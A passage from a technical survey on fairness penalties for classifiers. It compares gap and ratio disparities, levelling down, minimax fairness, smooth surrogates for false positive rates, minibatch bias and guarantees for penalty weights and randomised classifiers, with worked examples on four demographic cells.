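False positive rates of 2% and 1% differ by one percentage point, as do rates of 45% and 44%. But in the first case, people in one group are twice as likely to be wrongly marked positive. Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, argue that researchers should usually prefer ratios. They asked five sets of authors why their papers had used differences or ratios in training, and all five said they had used differences because earlier work had.

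Yeh and colleagues define the ratio disparity as 1 minus the smaller rate divided by the larger one. This equals the gap divided by the larger rate, so it is never smaller than the gap. For FPRs of 2% and 1%, the gap is 0.01 and the ratio disparity is 0.5. A tolerance on the ratio disparity therefore limits the gap as well, but a tolerance on the gap may allow almost any ratio when rates are low.

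Yeh and colleagues generated 1.5 million logistic regression models with random parameters for each setting they studied, using COMPAS and a lie-detection dataset. When the models did not receive the sensitive attribute or close proxies for it, the gaps in FPR and FNR were fairly small even without fairness training, but the ratio disparities still ranged from 0 to 1. A model could therefore meet a tolerance on the gap without having become meaningfully fairer. For overall accuracy, where the models' rates lay between 0.3 and 0.7, gaps and ratios moved almost together. The choice between gaps and ratios therefore matters most when FPR and FNR are close to zero.

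Using ratios also removes one way to lower a penalty without treating groups more equally. Changing randomly chosen decisions to "negative" shrinks every gap in FPR but leaves the ratios unchanged. Buyl and colleagues divide by the population rate for this reason. The Gini index, an inequality measure that Alabi and colleagues discuss, is also unaffected by such changes. It equals S divided by the product of K and the sum of the rates, which is 0.25 for the four cells.

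On the other hand, a ratio depends on which outcome one counts. Two groups with FPRs of 2% and 1% differ by a factor of two, but their true negative rates of 98% and 99%, which describe the same decisions, have a ratio close to 1. Ratios are also unstable near zero, because a single false positive in one group and none in the other gives the maximum disparity of 1. And if the concern is how many people a classifier harms, one extra false positive per hundred people is equally bad at any starting rate.

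A legal rule can also determine which measure to use. Agarwal and colleagues quote the "four-fifths rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which every group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. This rule uses a ratio of selection rates, not error rates.

In training, gap and ratio penalties may differ less than these examples suggest. When Yeh and colleagues trained models with a penalty on either the gap or the ratio disparity, the results lay along nearly the same line. A ratio penalty is a gap penalty whose weight rises as the rates fall, so a developer who tries many weights can reach similar models with either. Their analysis covers only two groups at a time, so it doesn't establish how well this holds for many overlapping groups.

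### Which groups a penalty acts on

Gradient-based training depends on the slope of the penalty, meaning how fast the penalty rises as a group's rate rises. Training pushes a rate down where the slope is positive and up where it is negative. The slopes follow from the definitions:

- R has a slope of 1 for the group with the highest rate, −1 for the group with the lowest, and 0 for the rest.
- If the group furthest from the mean lies above it, D has a slope of 1 − 1/K for that group and −1/K for every other group, since raising the other rates raises the mean. If the group lies below the mean, the signs reverse.
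- S has a slope of 2j − K − 1 for the group ranked j from the bottom, because this group is above j − 1 groups and below K − j.
- The sum of squared deviations has a slope of twice the group's deviation from the mean.

The table below lists the resulting slopes for the four cells. Two cells tie for the lowest rate, so each gets half the slope.

| Cell | FPR | R | D | S | Squared deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
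| Women under 40 | 30% | 1 | 0.75 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Men 40 and over | 20% | 0 | −0.25 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Women 40 and over | 10% | −0.5 | −0.25 | −2 | −0.15 |
| Men under 40 | 10% | −0.5 | −0.25 | −2 | −0.15 |

All four measures push hardest on women under 40, but they differ on men aged 40 and over. These men have an FPR of 20%, which is above the mean, so S and the squared deviations push it down. D pushes it up, because a higher rate for these men brings the mean closer to the rate of women under 40. Because D is a maximum, it acts mainly on the group furthest from the mean, and its slopes change abruptly when a different group becomes the furthest.

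The gradient of S with respect to a group's rate depends only on the group's rank, not on the size of its gaps. With squared deviations, the gradient is proportional to the deviation, so it shrinks as the rates come together and a small disparity may remain.

Buyl and colleagues offer a smooth version of the maximum, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which gives every group some weight. On the four cells, the largest relative deviation from the population rate is 1.14, but the smooth version is only 0.61. Women under 40 receive 43% of the weight, whereas a true maximum would give them all of it. With values of this size, the smooth maximum behaves partly like an average.

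These slopes concern group rates, but training changes decisions about individuals. When groups overlap, a decision about one person affects the penalty through all of that person's groups, and these effects add up. For S over the four marginal groups, correcting one false positive for a woman under 40 lowers S from 0.05 to 0.0445. Correcting one for a woman aged 40 or over lowers it by the same amount, because the two age groups are the same size and have equal rates. The penalty therefore does not favor correcting false positives for the younger women first.

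### Levelling down and the worst group's rate

The numbers in each column of the table of slopes add up to zero. This is true of any smooth measure that depends only on differences between rates, because raising every rate by the same amount leaves the differences unchanged. Such a penalty therefore cannot push some rates down without pushing others up.

As a result, R, D and S can all fall when the FPR rises for the groups where it is lowest. Suppose it rose from 10% to 20% for both women aged 40 and over and men under 40. Among 2,000 people, the classifier would wrongly mark 70 more as positive, raising the error rate by 3.5 points, and nobody would benefit. Yet R would fall from 0.20 to 0.10, D from 0.125 to 0.075 and S from 0.70 to 0.30. The ratio of the highest to the lowest rate would also fall, from 3 to 1.5. If the training objective is the error rate plus a weight times R, this change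 lowers the objective whenever the weight is above 0.35.

Philosophers call this "levelling down". *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) sets out the standard objection that someone who judges justice only by equality would prefer everyone being equally badly off to everyone being well off to different degrees. A penalty term is less extreme, because the training loss also counts accuracy. But the example shows that even a moderate weight can be enough for levelling down to reduce the total loss, unless training can find a way to narrow the gap that sacrifices less accuracy.

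Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, propose minimising the highest group error rate instead. Raising the error rate of a better-off group never reduces this maximum. If a classifier has the same error rate in every group, that rate is also its highest. The minimax classifier has the lowest possible highest rate, so none of its groups can have a higher error rate than under equality. The method also allows overlapping groups, and it avoids the negative weights that comparable algorithms for equal errors may put on some training examples. Such weights reward mistakes and rule out many standard training methods.

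Diana and colleagues compared minimax and equal-error classifiers on COMPAS, with groups defined by race and by sex. On the training data, the minimax classifier's group error rates ranged from about 0.295 to 0.325, while the equal-error classifier's were all between 0.38 and 0.39, so every group was worse off. Part of the difference probably comes from the training method, because Diana and colleagues note that one can equalise errors by taking a minimax classifier and adding mistakes for the better-off groups, which would have given every group an error rate of about 0.325. A second comparison, on predicting bicycle rentals in Seoul, shows the effect of equality more clearly. Equalising the errors raised those for autumn and winter to the level of the worst season, without reducing the error for any other season.

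Minimising the worst group's false positive rate (FPR) is not useful by itself, because marking nobody positive brings it to zero. Diana and colleagues therefore cap every group's FPR and minimise overall error under that cap. When they minimised overall error on COMPAS without a cap, the highest group FPR was about 0.37. Overall error was 0.39 with a cap of 0.05 and 0.44 with a cap of zero. The stricter caps protect people with negative labels largely by marking fewer people positive, so the choice of cap has to take the false negative rate into account.

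A penalty on the worst rate also does not measure equality, since it gives FPRs of 30% and 1% the same value as FPRs of 30% and 30%. If one group is hard to predict for reasons that training cannot change, the penalty does nothing for the others. Alabi and colleagues describe an objective that mixes the total loss across groups with the highest group loss, so it increases with every group's rate. This avoids levelling down and still rewards improvements in groups that are not the worst.

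The choice of groups also matters for caps. The classifier in the worked example would meet a 15% cap on the marginal FPRs but not the same cap on the FPRs of the four cells.

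## Replacing yes-or-no decisions with differentiable functions

A group's FPR is one count divided by another. If 100 women under 40 have negative labels, their FPR on the training data can be 30% or 31% but nothing in between. A small change to the model's parameters moves everyone's score slightly, but no decision changes, and the FPR stays the same, unless someone's score crosses the threshold. The FPR is therefore piecewise constant in the parameters. Its gradient is zero except at the jumps, where it does not exist. Every measure in the previous section is built from rates like this, so gradient descent cannot reduce any of them directly.

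The usual fix is a surrogate, a smooth function that stands in for the decision. Let f be a person's score, shifted so that the threshold is at zero. The real decision is 1 if f > 0 and 0 otherwise, and the surrogate s(f) replaces it. For a group with N negative and P positive labels:

soft FPR = (1/N) Σ s(f), over members with negative labels

soft FNR = (1/P) Σ (1 − s(f)), over members with positive labels

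soft error rate = (N × soft FPR + P × soft FNR) / (N + P)

The last line is the identity from the earlier sections, which holds for soft rates too.

Overlap causes no difficulty at this stage, because a person's s(f) enters the sum of every group they belong to. Buyl and colleagues' fairret software works this way. It uses a row of membership values for each person, one per group, and computes each rate as a weighted average. The values can be fractions, so if a developer has only another classifier's guess about someone's gender, 0.7 could stand for a 70% chance that the person is a woman.

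### Four families of surrogate

The table shows several surrogates at five scores, where f is the logarithm of the predicted odds of a positive label and p is the predicted probability.

| | Formula | f = −3 | f = −0.1 | f = 0.1 | f = 3 | f = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real decision | 1 if f > 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear | f | −3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 3 | 10 |
| One-sided linear | max(0, f) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 3 | 10 |
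| Hinge | max(0, 1 + f) | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 4 | 11 |
| Predicted probability | p = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)) | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Steep sigmoid, τ = 0.02 | 1 / (1 + e^(−(p − 0.5)/τ)) | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, study the difference between the real gap and the soft gap. This difference equals the average of (decision − s) in one group minus the same average in the other. A surrogate can therefore be far from the actual decision for everyone and still give the right gap, as long as its average error is the same in both groups, but training does not ensure this. Yao and colleagues, like several of the papers below, compare the groups' overall shares of positive decisions. Restricting the same formulas to people with negative labels gives the false positive rate case.

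**Linear and covariance proxies.** The simplest surrogate is the score itself, s(f) = f. Many papers write it as a covariance,

(1/n) Σ (z − z̄) f,

where z marks membership of a group and z̄ is its average. This is proportional to the difference between the mean scores of the two groups, so a value of zero means equal mean scores. It does not mean equal FPRs. Suppose four people in group A have scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four in group B have −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both means are zero, but the FPRs are 75% and 25%. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2019), in *Fairness-aware Classification*, give one dataset where the linear gap is 0 and the real gap 0.25, and another where the real gap is 0 and the linear gap 0.5. In the second dataset, a constraint on the linear gap would rule out a classifier that meets the actual requirement.

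Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* that the linear gap ignores the model's intercept. Adding 4 to all eight scores above marks everyone positive and closes the real gap, but the linear gap stays at zero. They also argue that flexible models can exploit the proxy. Such a model can shift a few people's scores a long way, which changes the group means a lot but changes hardly any decisions.

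Large scores cause a worse problem when the penalty has no absolute value around it. In *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints*, Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021) use a signed penalty because a developer who knows which group has the higher rate needs to shift the difference in only one direction. With a linear surrogate, this penalty has no lower bound. They prove that above a critical penalty weight, training can lower the whole objective without limit by sending a single parameter to infinity. In Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, the critical weight for equal shares of positive decisions was about 0.066. The feature responsible was an indicator for work in protective services, which applies to only 4% of people. An absolute value would stop the penalty from going below zero, but a few extreme scores could still dominate the group means.

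The hinge-type function max(0, f) improves on f by ignoring people below the threshold, but it still counts each false positive in proportion to its score. If 10 of 100 people in one group are false positives with a score of 1, and 40 of 100 in another are false positives with a score of 0.25, both soft rates are 0.1, even though the actual rates differ by 30 percentage points.

The hinge max(0, 1 + f) is never below the real decision, which makes it possible to bound the gap. Subtracting one upper bound from another proves nothing, so the trick is to rewrite the difference as a sum:

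FPR of A − FPR of B = FPR of A + (share of B's negatives marked negative) − 1.

Replacing both shares with hinge averages gives a convex upper bound on the real difference, so for a convex model class an algorithm can reliably find the best solution. Zhang and colleagues derive guarantees of this kind for a broad class of surrogates. But the hinge bound is very loose. Suppose both groups have identical scores, so that the real gap is zero. For any score f, max(0, 1 + f) + max(0, 1 − f) is at least 2, so the bound is at least 1, and a gap can never exceed 1 anyway. By the same arithmetic, the bounds for the two directions (A above B, and B above A) always add up to at least 2, so they cannot both be below 1. Lohaus and colleagues found this problem on a toy dataset, where two-sided bounds of this type had no solution for any tolerance up to 1.13.

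Fairret replaces the yes-or-no decision with the predicted probability, s = p. This is exactly right if the system marks each person positive at random with probability p. Few systems do this, and Buyl and colleagues acknowledge the danger that people will apply a fixed threshold to the scores instead.

With a fixed threshold, the soft gap can be very different from the real one. If everyone in group A has a probability of 0.51 and everyone in group B has 0.49, the real gap is 1 and the soft gap is 0.02. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proves that the discrepancy can be arbitrarily close to 1 and that no constant rescaling of the soft gap removes it. The soft gap can also overstate the real one. If A's probabilities are all 0.99 and B's are all 0.51, the soft gap is 0.48, but the real gap is zero because the classifier marks everyone positive. With a threshold of 0.5, the overstatement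 cannot exceed 0.5, because the mean probabilities of two groups with the same share above the threshold can differ by at most 0.5.

It may seem odd, then, that Bendekgey and Sudderth recommend the same function, which they call the sigmoid surrogate, and prove a guarantee for it. Twice the predicted probability is never below the real decision, and the rewriting used for the hinge then gives

real difference ≤ 1 + 2 × soft difference.

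To guarantee a real difference of at most 0.05, the soft difference would have to be −0.475, with A's mean probability far below B's. Bendekgey and Sudderth raise the penalty weight until the real gap, computed from actual decisions, is within tolerance. They do not aim for a soft gap of zero or use the bound to decide when to stop. Used this way, the surrogate only has to push the model in a useful direction. A method that penalises the absolute soft gap and aims for zero needs the soft gap to be close to the real one.

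**A steep sigmoid.** The SAFER method in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* applies a second sigmoid to the distance between the predicted probability and the threshold t:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−(p − t)/τ)).

The width τ controls how abruptly s goes from 0 to 1. In the example with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the soft gap is 0.24 with τ = 0.02 and 0.76 with τ = 0.005. The second value is still short of the real decision gap of 1, but much closer than the 0.02 gap between the probabilities. *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm* (Padh, Antognini and colleagues, 2020) proposes a similar function, tanh(c × max(0, f)), which approaches the real decision as c grows.

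The formula includes the threshold, so the soft rates describe only one decision rule. A developer who trains with a threshold of 0.5 and later changes it to 0.7 has penalised the FPRs for the wrong threshold.

### How close a steep sigmoid comes

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* bounds the error of the steep sigmoid. The soft gap and the real gap differ by at most

4Lτ log 2 + 2e^(−δ/τ).

Here δ is the half-width of a window around the threshold, and L is an upper limit on each group's density of predicted probabilities inside that window. For an FPR gap, the density includes only people with negative labels. If the probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the density would be 1 everywhere. If L = 2, an interval of width 0.01 inside the window contains at most 2% of a group's negatives.

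The bound comes from adding up individual errors. The area between the sigmoid and the step it replaces is 2τ log 2, so people inside the window contribute at most 2Lτ log 2 to the error in one group's rate. Someone outside the window contributes at most e^(−δ/τ). Both terms are then doubled because there are two groups.

| L = 2, δ = 0.2 | 4Lτ log 2 | 2e^(−δ/τ) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.02 | 0.1109 | 0.0001 | 0.111 |
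| τ = 0.005 | 0.0277 | less than 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.028 |

With τ = 0.02, the real gap can be as large as 11 points even when the soft gap is zero. That is more than twice the 5-point tolerance that Zhang and colleagues mention from British sex discrimination legislation. With τ = 0.005, the error is at most 2.8 points, which is within a tolerance of 5 points but too large for a tolerance of 1 point. Guaranteeing an error below 1 point would require a τ of about 0.0018.

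The actual error is usually much smaller than the bound. The sigmoid is too low just above the threshold and too high just below it, so the errors cancel if similar numbers of people are on both sides. The worst case occurs only when one group's scores are mostly just above the threshold and the other's are mostly just below. This is plausible because training moves the scores, and a penalty on the soft gap does not stop them from gathering near the threshold. L therefore depends on the trained model and can change during training. The bound also assumes a smooth distribution of probabilities, which a cell with 20 people does not have. For such a cell, counting the actual false positives is simpler.

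A drawback of making τ very small is that the surrogate becomes nearly as flat as the step function away from the threshold. The slope of the sigmoid at the threshold is 1/(4τ), which is 12.5 for τ = 0.02 and 50 for τ = 0.005. For someone whose predicted probability is 0.1 away from the threshold, the slopes are about 0.33 and 0.0000004. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* presents this concentration of the gradient near the threshold as an advantage, because the people there are the ones whose decisions can change. Buyl et al. and Padh et al. describe it as a loss of gradient quality.

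Both are right, and which matters more depends on the size of the group. If the density of predicted probabilities near the threshold is 1, then among 100 women under 40 with negative labels, about 12 have probabilities within 3τ of the threshold when τ = 0.02, but only about 3 do when τ = 0.005. A small group may have nobody in that range, in which case the penalty hardly changes its FPR, however high that FPR is.

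### Absolute values and maxima

Smoothing the decisions removes the jumps in the rates, but most penalties still contain an absolute value or a maximum, and these have kinks. The slope of |x| is 1 for positive x, −1 for negative x, and undefined at zero. A maximum has a kink wherever two groups tie for the largest value. Kinks are less serious than flat steps because the slope is usable almost everywhere. At a kink, an algorithm can use a subgradient, meaning any slope between those on either side.

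The slope of |x| does not shrink as the gap closes. If each training step changes the gap by 0.004, a gap of 0.001 becomes −0.003, then 0.001 again, until the step size comes down. Squaring the gap fixes this but makes the gradient very weak near equality. SAFER uses √(x² + ε²), which behaves like |x| for large gaps and like a square for small ones, and exceeds |x| by at most ε. SAFER also subtracts an allowance for sampling noise and ignores anything below zero, which creates another kink. It smooths this kink with the softplus function, w log(1 + e^(u/w)), which exceeds max(0, u) by at most w log 2. The paper's error bound for the whole penalty adds these two amounts to the error from the steep sigmoid.

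For a maximum of m terms, the standard replacement is the log-sum-exp function:

t × log(e^(x₁/t) + … + e^(xₘ/t)).

The log-sum-exp approximation is never below the true maximum, since the largest term alone already gives that value. It overshoots by at most t log m, because the sum of the m terms is at most m times the largest. Ten marginal groups have 45 pairwise gaps, so with t = 0.01 the overshoot can reach 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points, when all 45 gaps are equal.

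The parameter t also determines how much weight each group gets. In the worked example, the deviations from the mean of group rates are 0.125 for women under 40, 0.025 for men aged 40 and over, and 0.075 for the other two cells. With t = 0.01, women under 40 get 99% of the weight and the smooth maximum is 0.125, correct to three decimals. With t = 0.1, they get 39% and the smooth maximum is 0.22. Fairret fixes t at 1 and subtracts the logarithm of the number of groups so that the penalty is zero when all the rates are equal. The result can fall below the true maximum by up to log 4, or 1.39, for four groups. This is why Fairret's smooth maximum behaved much like an average on the relative deviations in the previous section.

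SAFER's noise allowance depends on the model's predictions, so differentiating the allowance along with the rest of the penalty could let training lower the penalty by increasing the estimated noise instead of reducing the gap. The method therefore treats the allowance as a constant when it computes each gradient, and updates it between steps.

### What the penalty does to one person's score

The gradient for a single person follows from the chain rule. For a penalty on FPRs, the push on the score of someone with a negative label is

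s′(f) × Σ (slope of the penalty with respect to the group's rate) / N,

where the sum runs over every group that contains the person, N is that group's number of negative labels, and s′ is the slope of the surrogate. A positive total pushes the score down.

The worked example has 400 women and 600 men, of whom 500 are under 40 and 500 are 40 or over, all with negative labels. If the classifier makes four fewer false positives among men under 40, the FPR is 15% for women, 12.7% for men, 13.2% for people under 40 and 14% for older people. The penalty here is the FPR gap between the sexes plus the gap between the age groups. A woman under 40 receives a weight of +1/400 in the penalty because women have the higher rate, and −1/500 because people under 40 have the lower one.

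| Cell | FPR | From the sex gap | From the age gap | Total | With a penalty on the cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 40 | 30% | +1/400 | −1/500 | +0.0005 | +0.0300 |
| Women 40 and over | 10% | +1/400 | +1/500 | +0.0045 | −0.0033 |
| Men under 40 | 9% | −1/600 | −1/500 | −0.0037 | −0.0075 |
| Men 40 and over | 20% | −1/600 | +1/500 | +0.0003 | +0.0050 |

The marginal penalty pushes nine times as hard on older women, whose FPR is 10%, as on women under 40, whose FPR is 30%. If the two contributions had been the same size, they would have cancelled, and the penalty would have had no effect on women under 40. The penalty in the last column, which is the sum of pairwise gaps over the four cells, pushes hardest on women under 40, partly because their FPR is the highest and partly because their cell has only 100 negatives, so each person counts for more. In a cell with 20 negatives,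 each person would count five times as much.

These coefficients are then multiplied by s′(f), the slope of the surrogate. A linear surrogate has the same slope for everyone, while a steep sigmoid is nearly flat away from the threshold, so the penalty mainly affects people near it.

Bendekgey and Sudderth show that with the surrogate s(f) = log(1 + e^f), which is also the standard log loss for a negative label, a signed penalty amounts to reweighting the training examples. When groups overlap, each example's weight includes the contributions from all of its groups. In a dataset of 2,000 people with penalty weight λ, examples with negative labels get a weight of 1 + 9λ for older women, 1 + λ for women under 40, and 1 − 7.3λ for men under 40. Once λ passes 0.14, the weight for men under 40 is negative, and training rewards false positives in that group.

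Changing one person's score also changes other people's scores, because they share the model's parameters. *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints* (2022) analyzes this effect for a single yes-or-no attribute. It splits several relaxed constraints, including equal FPR, into one term per person, and multiplies each term by a factor that depends on the features of both that person and the person affected. If a model cannot distinguish women under 40 from older women, both groups' scores will move together, whatever the coefficients are.

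Besides penalties that add up group contributions, Fairret offers one based on distance. It penalises the distance between the model's probabilities and the closest set for which every group's rate equals the current population rate. The software approximates these target probabilities in about ten optimisation steps, then holds them fixed while it computes the gradient. If groups do not overlap, penalties on the rates themselves push all of a group's probabilities by the same amount. The distance penalty pushes hardest on the highest probabilities in a group whose rate is too high, and on the lowest probabilities in a group whose rate is too low. If the decision threshold is fixed, many of the people with these probabilities are so far from it that their decisions will not change.

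### A smooth penalty for equal error rates

For group error rates, the sum over a person's groups is the same except that each denominator is the number of people in the group. The sign depends on the label, because lowering a group's error rate means lowering the scores of its negatives and raising the scores of its positives. One could use any of the surrogates above, but a common shortcut is to compare the groups' average training losses.

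Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech*, do this with a loss they call GAP, for "group accuracy parity":

GAP = (WCE of group 1 − WCE of group 0)².

WCE is weighted cross-entropy. Cross-entropy averages −log(q), where q is the probability that the model gives to a person's true label, and the weights make mistakes on the rarer label count for more. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2025), in *Fairly Accurate*, extend the idea to any number of groups:

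overall error + λ × Σ (CE of group i − CE of group j)², over all pairs of groups.

Their classifier identifies which ethnic groups a social media post is about, so one post can belong to several groups at once.

Minimising GAP does not necessarily minimise the difference in accuracy, although Gupta and colleagues say that the two correspond one-to-one. Suppose the model gives everyone in group A a probability of 0.6 for their true label. In group B, it gives 80% of people 0.9 and the other 20% only 0.12. Both groups have a cross-entropy of 0.51, so GAP is practically zero, but with a threshold of one half, the error rate is 0% in group A and 20% in group B. Gupta and colleagues concede that cross-entropy and accuracy do not correspond strictly for a single group, and taking a difference between two groups does not remove the discrepancy. The weights add another discrepancy, because a weighted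 loss tracks a mixture of FPR and FNR that need not match the group error rate.

Cross-entropy shares the hinge's weakness of having no upper limit. A mistake where the model gave the true label a probability of 0.001 has ten times the loss of a mistake at the threshold, so a few confident errors can determine a small group's average. GAP is better described as a penalty on unequal training loss, which often accompanies unequal error rates.

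*Fairly Accurate* argues for comparing pairs of groups instead of measuring each group's deviation from the mean, because pairs are easier to compute in parallel and deviations from a mean can hide disparities between small groups. The second reason does not apply to a squared penalty, where the two versions differ only by a constant factor, as in the previous section.

### Rates from small batches

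Neural networks usually train on small random batches of data. The average loss over a batch is an unbiased estimate of the average loss over the whole dataset, so its errors cancel over many batches. The absolute gap between two rates in a batch is a biased estimate, because noise in either direction makes a gap of zero look larger.

Suppose women under 40 with negative labels are 5% of the data, and their true FPR equals the population rate of 14%. A batch of 256 people contains about 13 of them. Their FPR in the batch will be off by about 8 percentage points on average, so the penalty measures a disparity of about 8 points where there is none. In a batch of 4,096, this false disparity would be about 2 points. If these women were only 0.5% of the data, 28% of batches of 256 would contain none of them, and their FPR in those batches would be undefined.

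The expected value of a squared-gap penalty is the true squared gap plus the variance of the estimate. For 13 people with an FPR of about 14%, the variance is about 0.0093. If the true gap were 2 percentage points, its square would be 0.0004, so about 96% of the expected penalty would be noise. These figures assume yes-or-no decisions. Soft rates vary less, although with a steep sigmoid their variance is nearly as high.

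The size of this noise depends on the classifier, so it does more than add a harmless constant to the penalty. The variance of an FPR is FPR × (1 − FPR) divided by the number of people, so reducing every group's FPR from 14% to 5% cuts the variance by about 60%. Training on small batches therefore favors models that mark fewer people positive, even when the groups' FPRs are already equal.

Penalizing the absolute gap also weakens the useful part of the gradient. If the true gap is 2 points and the standard error is 10 points, the gap measured on a batch has the wrong sign 42% of the time. Gradients from different batches then largely cancel, leaving about 16% of the strength they would have on the full dataset. The effect is strongest for small groups, which often have the largest disparities.

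Larger batches are the simplest remedy. Buyl and colleagues measured fairret's smooth maximum on batches of different sizes and found that small batches gave overestimates, while batches of about 1,024 came close to the value for the full test set of 39,133 people. They used 4,096 in training to be safe. But they tested only overall shares of positive decisions in marginal groups. An FPR uses only the negatives, and cells are smaller than marginal groups, so a penalty on cell FPRs would need considerably larger batches.

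Bendekgey and Sudderth avoid the bias by leaving out the absolute value. Their signed penalty is a sum over people, with each term divided by the group's count in the full dataset rather than in the batch. A batch then gives an unbiased estimate of the full sum, even if it contains nobody from some group. The developer has to know the direction of each gap in advance. Two groups have only one gap, but ten overlapping groups have 45 pairwise gaps, and their signs can change during training. The developer can keep the signs up to date by periodically recomputing the rates on the full training set, using the actual decisions instead of the surrogate.

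## What the training algorithms can guarantee

Gradient descent on a smooth penalty often reduces a disparity, but nobody can say in advance how much will remain. For some other training methods, researchers have proved limits on the remaining disparity. These limits apply to rates on the training data, and whether they also hold for new people is a statistical question. Each proof also assumes that an algorithm can solve part of the problem almost perfectly.

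### How large the penalty weight must be

Alabi and colleagues show how to replace a constraint with a penalty and still limit the disparity. Let f be the quantity to minimise, such as the error rate, and let g be the disparity minus its tolerance, so that the constraint is g ≤ 0. Training then minimises

f + Γ max(0, g),

where Γ is the penalty weight. Let opt be the lowest f among classifiers that meet the constraint. If training finds a classifier for which the sum is at most opt + ε, then

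f ≤ opt + ε and g ≤ (ε + R)/Γ.

Here R is the difference between the highest and lowest achievable values of f, no longer the largest pairwise gap. The result follows because the penalty Γ max(0, g) is at most opt + ε − f, and f is at least opt − R.

Suppose R is 0.5, training comes within ε = 0.01, and the developer accepts a violation of up to 0.02. Then Γ must be at least 0.51/0.02 = 25.5. If the tolerance for the FPR gap is 5 percentage points, the gap will be at most 7 points.

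This is a worst case, in which breaking the constraint could cut the error rate by 50 points. A smaller weight is often enough. If the achievable rates form a convex set, as they do for the randomised classifiers discussed below, there is a number λ*, called the Lagrange multiplier, such that each point of violation lowers the best achievable f by at most λ* points. For any Γ above λ*, the violation is then at most ε/(Γ − λ*). *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) derives a limit of this form and also a limit on the multiplier. In the example, a constant rule has no FPR gap, so it meets the 5-point tolerance with 5 points to spare, and λ* is therefore at most 0.5/0.05 = 10. With Γ = 25.5, the violation is at most 0.01/15.5, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

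All of this requires training to come within ε of the lowest possible value of the true penalised objective, computed from actual decisions. Gradient training of a neural network does not guarantee that, because it minimises a surrogate and may stop far from the global minimum. Even with exact rates, the objective can have a local minimum that is not the global one. Alabi and colleagues plot an example for lending, where the objective is the error rate plus a squared penalty on the difference between women's and men's shares of approved loans.

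A developer can still measure the violation on the training data after any kind of training. If it exceeds (ε + R)/Γ, training has fallen short. If it does not, the classifier nearly meets the constraint, but a much more accurate classifier might also have met it, since even a rule that marks nobody positive passes this check.

### Choosing a classifier by lot

Suppose a lender has two classifiers. Classifier A has an error rate of 20% and an FPR gap of 20 points, while B has an error rate of 30% and no gap. If the tolerance is 10 points, only B is acceptable. But a randomised classifier that uses A for a random half of the decisions and B for the rest has an error rate of 25% and a gap of 10 points, which is within the tolerance.

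Each rate of a mixture of classifiers is the average of the classifiers' rates, weighted by how often each one decides. The error rate and all the false positive rates are therefore linear in the mixing weights. The largest pairwise gap, the sum of gaps and the largest deviation from the mean are convex functions of the rates, so the error rate plus any of these penalties is convex in the mixing weights, and every local minimum is a global one. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) uses the same linearity to enforce several fairness definitions at once and to handle more than two classes.

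The problem is convex because the algorithm can mix classifiers, but it has to search an enormous set of them for good ones to include. The convexity does not extend to the parameters of a neural network, since averaging the parameters of two networks produces a third whose false positive and error rates need not lie between those of the first two.

One objection to choosing a classifier at random for each applicant is that two applicants with identical files can get different answers, and so can one applicant who applies twice. Another is that the rates are equal only on average over the draws. An equal mixture of two classifiers with 20-point gaps in opposite directions has no gap, but each decision still comes from a classifier that favours one group. If the lender drew once and used that classifier for everyone, the 20-point gap would return.

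Alabi and colleagues point out that fairness sometimes requires a lottery. If a city can build one facility and has two possible sites, each convenient for a different community, only a random choice gives both communities the same expected distance. Choosing a classifier at random matters less if the classifiers mostly agree, because the choice affects only the people on whom they disagree. A lender could derive each draw from the applicant's identity, so that applying again would not change the answer. Some applicants would still be refused when another draw would have approved them.

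Cotter and colleagues acknowledge that randomised classifiers are often unacceptable in practice. They suggest letting the mixture's classifiers vote or averaging their scores, but this is a heuristic, and the resulting classifier may not have the same rates as the mixture. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) also test methods that produce a single model, which they say come without guarantees.

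### The grid algorithm

The main algorithm of Alabi and colleagues works with the list of group rates rather than the classifier's parameters. It needs a solver for weighted classification, a program that takes any set of weights and finds the classifier with the lowest weighted sum of group rates.

1. Lay a grid over all possible lists of rates. One grid point might be an FPR of 12% and an FNR of 30% for women, and 13% and 31% for men.
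2. Compute the objective at each grid point and sort the points from best to worst. The objective depends only on the rates, so this step involves no training.
3. Take the best remaining point as a target. Start with any classifier, subtract the target rates from its rates, and give the differences to the solver as weights. Add the solver's classifier to the mixture, compute the mixture's rates, and repeat a fixed number of times.
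4. If the mixture's rates are now close enough to the target, return the mixture. Otherwise, go back to step 3 with the next grid point.

In step 3, if the mixture's FPR for women is 5 points too high, the solver receives a weight of 0.05 on that rate and looks for a classifier with fewer false positives among women. If the FPR for men is 2 points too low, the weight is −0.02, which rewards false positives among men. Repeating this brings the mixture's rates close to the achievable rates nearest the target, because the set of achievable rates is convex.

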